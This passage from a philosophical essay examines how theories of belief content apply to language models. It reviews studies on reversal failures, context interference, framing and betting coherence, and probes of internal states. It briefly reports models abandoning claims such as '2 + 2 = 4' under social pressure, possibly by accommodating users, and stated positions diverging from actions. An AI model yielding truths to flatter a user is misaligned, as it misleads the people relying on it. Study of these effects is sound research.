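- every state in D has some state in P as a part.

Suppose an assistant believes only that the file is in `src`, so D = {*f*}. It doesn't believe that either the file is in `src` or the tests pass, because *t* is a truthmaker for that sentence and isn't part of *f*. On the possible-worlds definition, the assistant would have to believe it.

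Believing "P and Q" still amounts to believing P and believing Q, and the order of the parts makes no difference. The other closure principles that Jago lists fail, including closure under entailment, belief in every logical truth, and the step from believing A and "if A, then B" to believing B. Someone can have inconsistent beliefs without believing everything. But anyone who believes both P and not-P must believe the contradiction "P and not-P", unless we also divide the belief state into fragments, which Jago says we can do.

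Jago's formal language has no numbers, so the application to 221 is an inference. The claim that 221 is composite amounts to a long disjunction (2 × 2 = 221, or 2 × 3 = 221, and so on) in which only 13 and 17 work. If all states are possible, the disjunction has the same truthmaker as "221 = 13 × 17", so the two contents are the same. If we allow impossible states, such as 11 × 19 being 221, these are truthmakers for "221 is composite" but not for the factorisation. The contents then differ, and a model can believe the factorisation without believing that 221 is composite, just as the assistant lacked the belief with "or". Jago needs some impossible states anyway, to represent people with inconsistent beliefs.

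By the same reasoning, a model could believe that 4 = 2 × 2 without believing that 4 is composite. Truthmakers don't explain why one of these failures is more likely than the other. Jago grants a related point about chess, Schwarz's example against fragmentation. A player who misses the best move may have all the right concepts and be thinking about the right subject, but lack time and memory, which the account leaves out.

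### Worlds where the impossible happens

We could instead keep the rule that a subject believes P if and only if B ⊆ P, and add *impossible worlds*. Let *w* be an impossible world in which 221 = 13 × 17 but 221 is prime. If a model leaves open only *w* and some possible worlds, it believes that 221 = 13 × 17, which is true in all of them, but not that 221 is composite, which is false in *w*. We can still define entailment as before, using only the possible worlds.

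This works almost too well. As Hoek notes, philosophers typically treat impossible worlds as collections of sentences. If any collection will do, take any list of sentences X, and let *w*ₓ be the world in which exactly the sentences on that list are true. A subject with

B = {*w*ₓ}

believes everything on the list and nothing else. The list might contain "Paris is in France and 221 is prime" but neither half of it. No closure principle survives, and the theory permits any pattern of error whatever. An interpretationist couldn't predict anything from it.

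A natural constraint is to exclude worlds in which obvious inferences fail. Consider a short argument:

1. 221 = 13 × 17.
2. So 13 divides 221.
3. So 221 has a factor other than 1 and itself.
4. So 221 is composite.

In a world where line 1 is true and line 4 is false, one of the steps must fail. But every step is obvious, so the constraint excludes all such worlds, and a model that believes line 1 must believe line 4. The same holds for longer proofs, so anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would believe every theorem reachable from them by obvious steps, which is very nearly the omniscience we wanted to avoid. Elga and Rayo's chain proof raised the same problem for credences.

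We could let some obvious steps fail, but then we would have to say which. Jago compares the problem to the puzzle about a heap of sand. Taking away one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap, yet taking away enough of them does. In his view, a believer stops following a proof somewhere, but there is never a trivial step at which the believer definitely believes the premise and definitely fails to believe the conclusion. That is plausible for a long proof but less convincing for a model that writes line 3 and then calls 221 prime, though Jago could reply that such a model means something unusual by its words. He accepts that, on his view, any interesting logic of belief has to idealise.

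### Contents relative to a question

Yalcin (2008), in *Modality and Inquiry*, starts from the idea that real believers distinguish only so many possibilities. A question divides the possible worlds into groups, one for each complete answer. The division is a *partition*, and the groups are its *cells*. In the earlier example with four worlds, the file is in `src` in w1 and w2, and the tests pass in w1 and w3. The question whether the file is in `src` gives the partition

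{w1, w2}, {w3, w4}.

A content is *visible* on a partition if each cell lies wholly inside or wholly outside the content. "The file is in `src` or the tests pass" is true in w1, w2 and w3, so it splits the cell {w3, w4} and isn't visible. An assistant that has considered only where the file is holds this belief implicitly, but can't use the belief until it considers a finer question.

Closure under entailment therefore holds among visible contents but not in general. Yalcin recognises that even this restricted closure may be too strong. If someone believes four independent propositions relative to a partition of sixteen cells, 2¹⁵ = 32,768 beliefs are available to them.

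For Yalcin, contents are still sets of worlds, but for Hoek, a content is a pair ⟨Q, A⟩ of a question and an answer to it. On Hoek's view, believing that Paul is going to Paris next week in answer to "When is Paul going to Paris?" therefore has a different content from believing it in answer to "Where is Paul going next week?"

Hoek calls a question R part of a question Q if every complete answer to Q entails a complete answer to R. For example, "What month is it?" is part of "What date is it?" Someone with beliefs about a question also believes whatever those beliefs entail about its parts, and their beliefs about the parts inform their beliefs about the whole. Otherwise, beliefs needn't combine. Someone can believe that Hob is taller than Nob, that Nob is taller than Cob, and that Cob is taller than Hob, as long as they never consider all three heights together.

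This gives an attractive account of reasoning. Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George, who is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married one? In a survey by Toplak and Stanovich that Hoek reports, 86% of people said the information didn't settle the question. But the answer is yes, because if Kate is married, Jack is looking at a married person, and if she isn't, she is an unmarried person looking at George. According to Hoek, people had the information they needed but hadn't asked whether Kate was married. A user could raise that question for a language model by adding it to the prompt.

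The account doesn't help with 221 itself. "Is 221 composite?" has the same answer in every possible world, so its partition has one cell containing all the worlds. So does "What is 13 × 17?" By the definition, they are the same question with the same true answer, so the two beliefs are the same. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal make this objection in *Idle Questions*, using the number 107. They point out that on Hoek's account, anyone who believes that 107 either is or isn't prime believes that it is prime.

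Questions about unknown numbers work a little better. Suppose a user's locker number is 221. If a model believes this only in answer to "Is the locker number 221?", it needn't believe that the number is composite. But any complete answer to "What is the locker number?" entails an answer to "Is the locker number composite?" A model that believes that the number is 221 in answer to the wider question must therefore also believe that it is composite, along with every other mathematical fact about it. Kipper and colleagues give the same argument about the security code on a debit card. The argument is strong, because people can know a code by heart without knowing whether it is prime.

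Adding impossible worlds wouldn't fix the account, because in some of them it is 5 July but not July. "What month is it?" would then no longer be part of "What date is it?", and the rules about parts would have nothing to apply to.

### A believer that always answers a prompt

Stalnaker considered question-relative belief in 1991 but doubted it would work for anything beyond "expert systems and people who staff information booths". Hoek (2022) responds in *Questions in Action* that every choice raises a question. A choice raises Q if, within each cell of Q, each option has the same payoff throughout. In his example, Juliet finds a smudged phone message, recognises Romeo's number from its last four digits, 6300, and hurries to his house. Later, in a phone booth, she can dial only the beginning of the number. Hoek says she faces different questions in the two places. But Kipper and colleagues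 argue that in the booth she faces "What is Romeo's number?", which has "Does it end in 6300?" as a part, so by Hoek's rules her two beliefs should combine and she should be able to finish dialling.

Stalnaker's doubt matters less for a chatbot, which is a lot like an information booth. Yalcin and Hoek had other believers in mind, but their approach has clear implications for one that is always answering a prompt. A model's answers may vary between "Is the locker number 221?" and "What is the locker number?", because the partitions differ. They shouldn't vary when "Is the locker number prime?" is reworded as "Is the locker number a prime number?" or translated into French, or when the options in a multiple-choice question are reversed, because none of these changes affects the partition.

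Some rewordings make this hard to accept. "Is the locker number a three-digit prime?" has the same partition as a question that lists all the three-digit primes and asks whether the number is among them. With the list, a model only has to look for 221 in the prompt, but without it the model has to do some arithmetic or remember the result. We would expect more mistakes without the list, but question-relative belief gives us no reason to expect them.

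Yalcin does connect questions with effort. The more cells a partition has, the more information it takes to represent, measured in bits as the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells. Murillo Vargas (2025), in *SSPP 2025*, similarly argues that sensitivity to questions could in principle reduce the amount of computation needed. But the number of cells is a poor guide to difficulty. Kipper, Kocurek and Soysal, in *The Role of Questions, Circumstances, and Algorithms in Belief*, compare two questions about a chess game. "What is the position?" carries about 133 bits and "Is there a forced checkmate?" only one, yet anyone can see where the pieces are, while finding the checkmate may take far too long. "Is the locker number prime?" also carries only one bit.

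If a model's answers change with the wording alone, a defender of question-relative belief could dismiss the changes as slips, provided they are rare. Kipper and colleagues offer a more general alternative. Their account keeps Soysal's idea that a believer needs a fast enough procedure, and ties each belief to the circumstances in which the believer can act on it. Those circumstances can include wording, stress and even loud music. But the content of a belief is still a set of possible worlds, as in Elga and Rayo's access tables, so the account doesn't make contents any finer.

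## How model answers change with wording, framing and context

On any theory of content, some changes to a question's wording leave its content the same. Experiments with language models show which changes affect the answers. These experiments were not designed to compare theories of content, so every statement below about what a result means under a given theory is an inference.

Sampling alone can also change a model's answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) asked models the same questions repeatedly, using questions for which neither ambiguity nor indifference could excuse a contradiction. The leading models rarely contradicted themselves, but models fine-tuned (trained further) on narrow data often did, for example by taking incompatible positions on AI safety. So if a leading model reverses a clear answer after its prompt changes, sampling is seldom the whole explanation.

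### The same fact in the other direction

"Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" are true in exactly the same possible worlds. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-3 on such invented facts, paraphrasing each one 30 times but keeping its two parts in the same order. For facts trained with the description first, the largest model gave the right name for 96.7% of descriptions but the right description for 0.1% of names. For facts trained with the name first, it gave the right description for 50.0% of names but the right name for 0.0% of descriptions, and the right name was no more probable than a random one.

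The effect was milder in questions about real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This evidence is less direct, because nobody outside OpenAI could check how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data, and the model may have learnt during training to avoid questions about private individuals. But older models without that kind of training showed the same pattern.

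A single belief state can't easily accommodate this. With 221, a defender of possible-worlds contents could say that the model was ignorant about a sentence. But it is a contingent matter who composed a piece of music. If Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies* in every world the model leaves open, the model should be able to answer either question. The model doesn't seem to misunderstand the reversed sentence either, since models reverse such statements without trouble when the original is in the prompt.

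Finer contents help less to explain this failure than one might expect. Lois Lane thinks of one man in two ways, but both questions about Hawthorne use the same name and the same description. An inferential-role theorist could correctly say that training produced a state that leads from the description to the name and not back, but this only redescribes the failure. An access table with one row for each direction describes it at least as well. Elga and Rayo's comparison with a phone book applies almost literally, since a phone book contains every listing but is sorted by name, which makes it hard to find a name from a number.

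Newer models still have the problem, in a form that fits this reading even better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could reproduce it when given the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered each of four questions correctly, two in the direction of the original text and two in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they couldn't recall 25–33% of them, and reverse questions were harder than direct ones. When the models only had to pick the right answer from a list, they did no worse on reverse questions. Reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but couldn't recall without it.

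In terms of the access table, an encoded fact is available under at least one condition, and a known fact is available under all four that Calderon and colleagues tested. A few broad conditions account for much of the failure: the direction of the question, whether the answer is shown, whether the model reasons first, and how obscure the fact is. These conditions also apply to untested facts, so the table avoids the objection that a table with one row per prompt predicts nothing.

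Reversal failures seem to come from the order of words in the training data. In controlled experiments in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), models that had seen facts in both orders answered almost equally well in both directions, and the failures did not come from misunderstanding what the inverse of a relation is. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a small model's success on reversed facts from almost zero to 50% by changing its training data. If a model understood the relation all along, there is little reason to say that it attached a different content to the reversed sentence.

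Changes in wording smaller than a change of direction usually matter less. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) mentions tests by Moore and colleagues in which models gave fairly consistent answers to simple factual questions across paraphrases, translations and formats, but were less consistent on controversial topics. Possible-worlds and question-relative accounts predict the consistency but don't readily explain why controversy should reduce it. On a psychological account, two phrasings of a disputed policy may well call up different considerations, which could explain the reduction.

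### The same fact with other text around it

A model that answers a question correctly every time may not have a firm belief about the answer. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly in all 30 samples. When they added misleading context, its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. In their example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until other speakers in the prompt agreed that it was Jacob Palis.

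This is compatible with a single belief state, because what other people say is evidence, and someone who trusts a panel may reasonably give up an answer they had never doubted. The same study also includes a second kind of interference, in which the added text contains only truths about the wrong candidate, such as facts about Leibniz when the right answer is Newton. Those facts normally give no reason to doubt that the answer is Newton, so a believer with one credence function should hardly be swayed. A model that is swayed is responding to the mention of a name, not to evidence. We could describe that with another row in the access table, but, as Norby would point out, a cue that makes one name easier to produce explains it without a second belief state.

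Xu and colleagues also wanted to predict which answers would survive. For each fact they wrote questions about related facts and combined the results in a score,

score = p × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m),

where p is how often the model answers the original question correctly and p₁ to pₘ are the same frequencies for m related questions. A model that always gets the original right but gets two neighbours right 90% and 40% of the time scores 1 × √0.36 = 0.6. Among answers that had been perfectly consistent, they compared the 35% with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from other speakers, accuracy in Qwen3-30B fell by 17.6% in the high group and 28.8% in the low group. A version of the model that reasons before answering lost 11.3% and 22.6%.

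This fits an inferential-role theory. A model that can name the vice-president but knows nothing else about him resembles Stich's Mrs. T, who still says that McKinley was assassinated but can no longer say whether he is dead. The model's answer has few connections to other answers that could keep it stable. But the score measures whether the neighbouring answers are correct, not whether the model infers anything from them. If a person is well documented, the model could have learnt both the answer and the neighbouring facts better, without either supporting the other.

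Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, come closer to measuring support. Suppose a model finds "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally probable but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The belief about Oslo is then easier to upset. They define the stability of a belief P as the share of the model's other beliefs and open questions x for which

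Pr(P | x) > t,

where t is the lowest probability at which the model still counts as believing something. They estimated the probabilities with probes of 12 models' activations, and then challenged the models in conversation. Comparing beliefs of equal probability, they found that the less stable ones moved more in 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject.

These results don't require fragmentation. Two claims can have the same probability in a single credence function, and new information can still change one probability more than the other, just as a person may be equally sure of two things but easier to talk out of one. This explanation works only for contingent claims, because on the possible-worlds account every truth of arithmetic always has probability 1 and so should be perfectly stable.

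Sokol and colleagues tested that informally. They chose five propositions that people would normally refuse to give up, including that the Earth is round, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. In conversations of 20 turns, they applied social pressure and general sceptical arguments but offered no evidence against the proposition. They recorded a failure if a model endorsed the opposite claim or explicitly suspended judgement in any of five runs. All eight models from October 2025 failed. Some of their eight successors from February 2026 resisted for longer and rejected the kinds of social pressure that had worked before, but each of them could still be led to withdraw a claim it had at first defended.

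If contents are sets of worlds, a model that withdraws "2 + 2 = 4" can only have changed its view of a sentence, or what it is willing to say. A role theorist would want to know whether the model would now add up a bill differently. The experiment can't settle this, since it recorded only the positions that models expressed. In one conversation about a flat Earth, GPT-4o did draw some inferences, describing ships and a sun that fitted the claim, but a novelist could do the same without believing it. Sokol and colleagues allow that the models may have been accommodating the user, and they did not test people in the same conversations. They also counted a model as failing if it failed in any run, which shows only that a failure is possible, not that it is common.

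Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, studied models' actions as well as their statements. They asked models for their positions, had them debate, read or do research, and asked again. They also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a software tool implied a position. After ten rounds of debate on moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 had changed 54.7% of its stated positions and 40.6% of its tool choices. Claude 4 Sonnet had changed a smaller share of its stated positions (24.9%) than of its tool choices (40.0%). In a separate test on political questions, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its stated positions after reading long texts. GPT-5 changed 13.5% after reading but only 1.7% after doing its own research, so sampling noise can hardly explain the effect of reading.

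Much of this may be ordinary persuasion, which every account of belief allows, but persuasion less easily explains the gap between words and choices. If Claude's new arguments had altered one belief state, and that state guided both its statements and its actions, the two should have shifted roughly together. Egan's version of fragmentation permits such a gap because it pairs belief states with kinds of behaviour as well as with situations. But a model may also use different standards for agreeing with a statement and for choosing a tool, so a single change of belief could be enough to alter one and not the other.

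### The same decision in different frames

To separate thresholds from beliefs, we need many decisions about the same matter. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, collects such decisions from nine models, ranging from Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, in three settings. In the first, the model read a medical profile and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read a transcript of the party game Werewolf and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it read a description of a social science experiment and judged which of two groups would score higher. Each setting had 500 cases, and each model produced 16 outputs per case. Three of these reported how likely the event was, as a number, a range and a verbal rating. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions.

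One decision was a plain recommendation, such as whether to screen the patient. The remaining 12 came in matched sets of three. In one set, a prompt tells the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. A third states that missing a case costs 4 times as much as a false alarm. For a believer with credence z who wants the highest expected score, a bet that wins r points and loses 1 is worth taking if

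rz > 1 − z, which means z > 1/(r + 1).

With r = 4 the threshold is 20%, so the same decision is right for all three prompts. The other sets had thresholds of 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder write z for the hidden number, the model's degree of belief in a given case, and assume that the probability of a yes to decision j follows

logit(Pr(yes)) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(z), with βⱼ > 0,

where logit(x) is the natural logarithm of x/(1 − x). The restriction on βⱼ means that a higher degree of belief always makes a yes more likely. A model is evenly balanced between yes and no when logit(z) = −αⱼ/βⱼ. If αⱼ is 1.39 and βⱼ is 1, this happens at z = 0.2, exactly where the instructions put the threshold.

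The researchers estimated the α and β values from one group of cases and made predictions about another. For each new case, they worked out z from the three reports alone and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80–95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60–90% of the variation in the outputs. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the most capable models, predictions stayed accurate even for a framing or setting that the researchers had left out when fitting the equations. A single numerical report from these models had over 90% of the predictive power of all their other answers combined.

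Standard decision theory with possible-worlds contents predicts this pattern, since a single credence should guide every decision about the same event. The result is also a reason not to posit fragmentation needlessly. If a model had one credence for bets and another for medical instructions, adding a second hidden number should have improved the predictions, but it made almost no difference when Smolin and Wilder tried it.

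Weaker models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. Their answers still rose and fell with the same hidden number, so the framing seems to have changed their threshold for acting, and not necessarily their beliefs. Smolin and Wilder say this might be risk aversion. An observer who saw only one refused bet and one accepted instruction might have attributed two conflicting beliefs to a model that had a single belief and used a different decision rule for each framing. The effect largely disappears in the strongest models.

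One can also test whether information affects a decision without passing through z. Suppose two patients have the same z, but the model recommends screening only for the one who turns out to be ill. Its decision would then depend on information about the patient that its measured belief does not include, as one would expect if separate belief states guided reports and actions. In the most capable models, the average size of this effect stayed below 5% relative to the outcome's base rate.

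The study does not, however, test whether beliefs depend on modes of presentation. All 16 prompts describe the patient in the same words and name the disease in the same way, and only the task changes. To look for a case like Lois Lane's, one would have to refer to a condition by name in some prompts and by its symptoms in others, then check whether one z still predicted all the answers.

In a further experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models of different ability reason in writing about 30 cases in each setting. Each model reasoned about each case five separate times, without having to settle on a number. The researchers then drew five probability reports from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in reports on the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reports also generally predicted decisions better when both followed the same piece of reasoning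 than when they followed different reasoning about the same case.

The model receives no new facts about the patient while it reasons, so on the unfragmented possible-worlds account, the profile should fix the credence at once and reasoning should not change it. Elga and Rayo treat reasoning as a change to the access table, so they expect the credence to change. On a psychological account, each text might make the model represent the patient differently, say as an old man or as someone with normal weight. Both the access-table and psychological accounts fit the result. The result also affects whether we should attribute a belief to the model or to an instance of it.

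Older models are less consistent. In *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, how likely certain future events were. They then showed the models prediction market odds and asked them to bet in line with their beliefs. Each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often placed most of their bets on the other side.

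The market odds are evidence and could have changed the models' probabilities, but that would not justify this mistake. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and the market implies 0.8. The model should bet against the event. If it gives the market some weight and moves to 0.7, it should bet less but still against the event, because any compromise between 0.6 and 0.8 is below 0.8.

The bets were also consistent, in that each model mostly chose the same side under two different rules for valuing money. A fragmentationist could take this as a sign of two steady belief states, one for reporting and one for betting. But a habit of backing the favourite would produce equally steady bets without a second belief. Individuating contents more finely doesn't explain the difference between report and bet, because both concern the same event and the model doesn't obviously think of it differently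 in each case.

Pal and colleagues found other weaknesses. Given more measurements for a patient, every model except GPT-4o predicted diabetes less accurately. When a user said an answer was wrong, models tended to keep the answers they were more confident in, but on one set of factual questions Llama 3.1 8B did almost exactly the opposite. These results needn't conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, because the models, tasks and methods differ, and the later study also found its weaker models incoherent in places. Coherence has to be measured for each model, and can't be assumed because the word "belief" fits another one.

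### The same answer with a different response to evidence

Two believers can give the same answer now and part company as soon as they learn something. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, studied this with coins. Someone who starts with no idea of a coin's bias and sees k heads in n tosses should expect heads next with probability

(k + 1)/(n + 2).

After one head in two tosses and after 20 heads in 40, the answer is 0.5 both times. But the next few tosses should change the first estimate much more than the second. Li and colleagues call the number of new tosses that a current estimate is worth its weight. (They call the estimate itself the belief's "content", which is a different use of the word from the one here.)

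In one experiment, nine models of very different sizes received the same evidence both as a written-out record of 64 coin tosses and as a summary of how many were heads, each followed by new tosses. An ideal reasoner would treat both forms as worth 64 observations. Depending on the model, the record counted as 20 to 53 observations and the summary as 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

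This difference changes how far new evidence moves an estimate. If 32 of 64 tosses come up heads, and then 12 of the next 16 do, the estimate should rise from 0.50 to 45/82, or about 0.55. A reasoner who gave the original evidence a weight of only 9 would go to about 0.65, and one who gave it a weight of 151 would go only to 0.52. The weight also varied with the question. In the largest model, the summary had the weight of 9 observations when the researchers asked how many heads to expect in 100 tosses, and 25 when they asked for the probability of heads on the next toss.

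Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of the evidence and instead work out each answer afresh from the text in their context. Consistent with this, when three of the models reasoned before answering, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and used the total, even when they had miscounted. The 64 observations then had the weight of 58 to 67 in either form.

For a single credence function, the order of the tosses is irrelevant to the coin's bias, so the record and the summary should lead to the same belief and the same later changes to it. Access tables can represent the difference because each row contains a whole probability function, not just one number. The row for summaries could match the row for records on the next toss but differ on what to expect after 16 more. In the Hawthorne case, the model had information it couldn't get at, but it would be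 odd to say that here, since the tosses are all in the prompt. The model has to convert them into a count, which is much closer to what Schwarz says about format.

The record and the summary seem to give the model beliefs with the same content, even though it draws different conclusions from them when new tosses arrive. Similarly, a doctor who has seen a thousand cases and a patient who has seen two may both think a treatment works half the time, and we would say that they agree for now. The weight of evidence is better treated as a feature of the state of believing than as part of the content. A role theorist can say this, but then faces the familiar problem of choosing which inferences to leave out of what fixes content.

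### What one credence leaves untested

A stable credence in one yes-or-no question does not show that a model's beliefs are closed under entailment. Smolin and Wilder ask about kidney disease in 16 ways, but never ask whether the patient has any chronic disease. A model could give kidney disease a credence of 0.3 and chronic disease 0.2, which no credence function allows, and still make every decision about kidney disease consistently. The coin experiment has the same limitation, because all its questions are about a single coin.

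Werewolf could be used to test whether a model that is coherent about each player is also coherent about the group. In one game from the study, the model plays the doctor, and two of the six other surviving players are werewolves, so its credences that each of the six is a werewolf should add up to 2. Smolin and Wilder asked about one player in each case, so this test would require asking about the other five as well.

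Earlier studies compared related claims, but with models that are now old. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) tested whether models' probability judgements about related events obeyed the identities of probability theory, and found that they often violated them in the same ways people's judgements do. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) tested directly whether models' answers respected entailments. Coherence improved somewhat with model size, but not reliably. We can't infer from these results how current models would do, but the studies are examples of the right kind of experiment.

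Beliefs can also guide action successfully without obeying the laws of probability. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the source of some of the conditions that Smolin and Wilder use, notes that a decision maker may truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent as probabilities. A fragmentationist can therefore accept the whole framing result, because each question may have its own well-behaved credence even if the credences for different questions are inconsistent with one another.

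### Whether the methods measure credences

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, think it plausible but unproven that language models have credences. Even if models do have credences, the usual measurements may not track them. A model's report of its own confidence is randomly sampled, so the model could have given a different number. Averaging over many samples helps, but the spread of the answers depends partly on settings the user chooses.

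The most important setting is the temperature T. The network gives each possible token i a score xᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

pᵢ = e^(xᵢ/T) / Σₖ e^(xₖ/T).

If there are only two tokens and their scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 0.73 at a temperature of T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.62 at T = 2, although the model is the same in each case. Keeling and Street suggest using T = 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all the tokens rather than only the most likely ones. But they see no established reason why the spread of answers should match a degree of belief even then.

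This worry applies to some of the studies above. Xu and colleagues drew their 30 samples at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers look more consistent than they would at a temperature of 1. A one-word answer with a single rival and a probability of 0.95 at a temperature of 1 would appear in all 30 samples about 21% of the time at that temperature, but about 64% of the time at 0.7. So some of the answers that later collapsed may have been less secure from the start than their appearance in all 30 samples suggests.

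Smolin and Wilder used a temperature of 1. They infer a credence from several outputs and then check it against others, which is a much better safeguard than relying on a single output. It is still unclear what kind of credence they have measured. Keeling and Street distinguish credences as real mental states that help to cause behaviour from credences as numbers that an observer constructs to describe choices. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean real mental states. The hidden number z is a successful construction, which may be enough for an interpretationist. A representationalist would also want to find an internal state that produces the answers, because several unconnected processes could in principle generate outputs that one number summarises.

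## What internal measurements show about sameness of content

Smolin and Wilder's hidden number summarises a model's answers without locating anything inside the model, but researchers can also examine the activations directly. If a model has a single internal state for "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup", and that state controls how it uses either sentence, that is some reason to say the model treats the sentences as having the same content. Finding two states would be weaker evidence that the contents differ, because separate states can have the same content.

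### How researchers train a probe

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect sentences they know to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country". They run each sentence through the model and record the activations for its last word at one layer (one stage of the network's calculation). They use the last word because information in these models flows only forwards, so the activations for earlier words can't reflect the whole sentence.

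The probe receives those activations and never sees the sentence. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes

p = σ(w · h + b),

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b, and leaves the model alone, until p is close to 1 for truths and close to 0 for falsehoods. The weights w pick out a direction among the possible activations, and the probe scores a sentence by how far its activations lie in that direction.

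A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about which of these sentences are true, but the model may not use it. Levinstein and Herrmann compare the probe to a man whose uncle gives stock tips that are always wrong. The nephew can forecast prices very well just by reversing every tip. But the forecasts aren't the uncle's beliefs, and the uncle doesn't use them when he buys stocks.

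A further problem with arithmetic is that a powerful enough probe could do the calculation itself. A model that can repeat the number 221 must encode its digits somewhere in its activations, and the probe could try to factor the number from those digits. Its output would then not show what the model believes about 221. Simple probes avoid this but may miss information that is there. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that a linear probe correctly predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions 31.85% of the time, while a more flexible attention probe did so 87.98% of the time. To check that the flexible probe wasn't learning the task itself, the researchers trained an identical one on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This check is weaker than it seems, because random labels could hardly have taught the right answers even to a probe capable of learning the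 task.

The better check is to intervene, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board. If researchers shift the activations along the probe's direction and the model's outputs change to match, the model was using the information the probe detects.

### Four conditions for a belief-like state

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

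- *Accuracy*: on questions where we would expect the model to be right, the state should mostly match the truth.
- *Coherence*: the beliefs we read should be roughly consistent, should not change when we rephrase a sentence without altering its meaning, and should extend to logical combinations of sentences.
- *Uniformity*: the same way of reading the state should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
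- *Use*: the model should rely on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to output.

They illustrate use with an imaginary case in which a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers shift the model's activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it then recommends holding up a newspaper instead, the internal state they changed was functioning as a belief.

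No probe can qualify on accuracy alone, because in any set of sentences that we can confidently label, truth coincides with other properties, such as being true and commonly believed. Coherence doesn't remove these rivals. For any property F, Levinstein and Herrmann point out,

Pr(x is true and has F) + Pr(x is false or lacks F) = 1,

so a probe for "true and commonly believed" can obey the laws of probability just as well as a probe for truth.

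### One belief for one state of affairs

The coherence condition requires b(s) = b(t) whenever sentences s and t mean the same, where b(s) is the credence that a probe reads for s. Applying it therefore requires a theory of when two sentences have the same content. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of two sentences about the cup and the dog, which they hold express the same state of affairs even though no rule for "and", "or" or "not" turns one into the other. They also hold that we want to measure belief about the world rather than superficial features of a sentence.

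This is the possible-worlds criterion if two sentences express the same state of affairs whenever they are true in the same possible worlds. Another of their examples favors that criterion more strongly. They would not know what to make of a model with very different beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". The second sentence isn't a paraphrase of the first, because "smaller than or equal to" also covers equal numbers. On the possible-worlds view, the two have the same content because both are true in every world. An inferential-role theorist could instead explain the bafflement by saying that the second sentence follows from the first in one easy step, which we expect anyone who understands both to take.

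Applied strictly, the condition would require a credence of 1 in every mathematical truth, including "221 is not prime". Herrmann and Levinstein ask only for approximate coherence, and they note that people fall short of the ideal too. So Herrmann and Levinstein lean towards possible-worlds contents but are not committed to them.

However, using coherence to choose between probes risks rejecting an accurate one. A perfect probe of Lois Lane's beliefs would give a high reading for "Superman can fly" and a low one for "Clark Kent can fly". Because the two sentences describe the same state of affairs, the coherence condition would count this correct result against the probe. A researcher who kept searching until the two readings matched would end up measuring some other state of Lois's brain. A probe selected for treating two sentences alike therefore can't show whether a model treats them alike.

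Researchers would do better to train the probe on unrelated sentences and compare its readings for the pair with the model's behaviour. If the readings differ but the model answers and acts the same way on both sentences, the probe is probably at fault. If the model's behaviour also differs, and researchers can change that behaviour by shifting the activations for either sentence, the readings are probably right.

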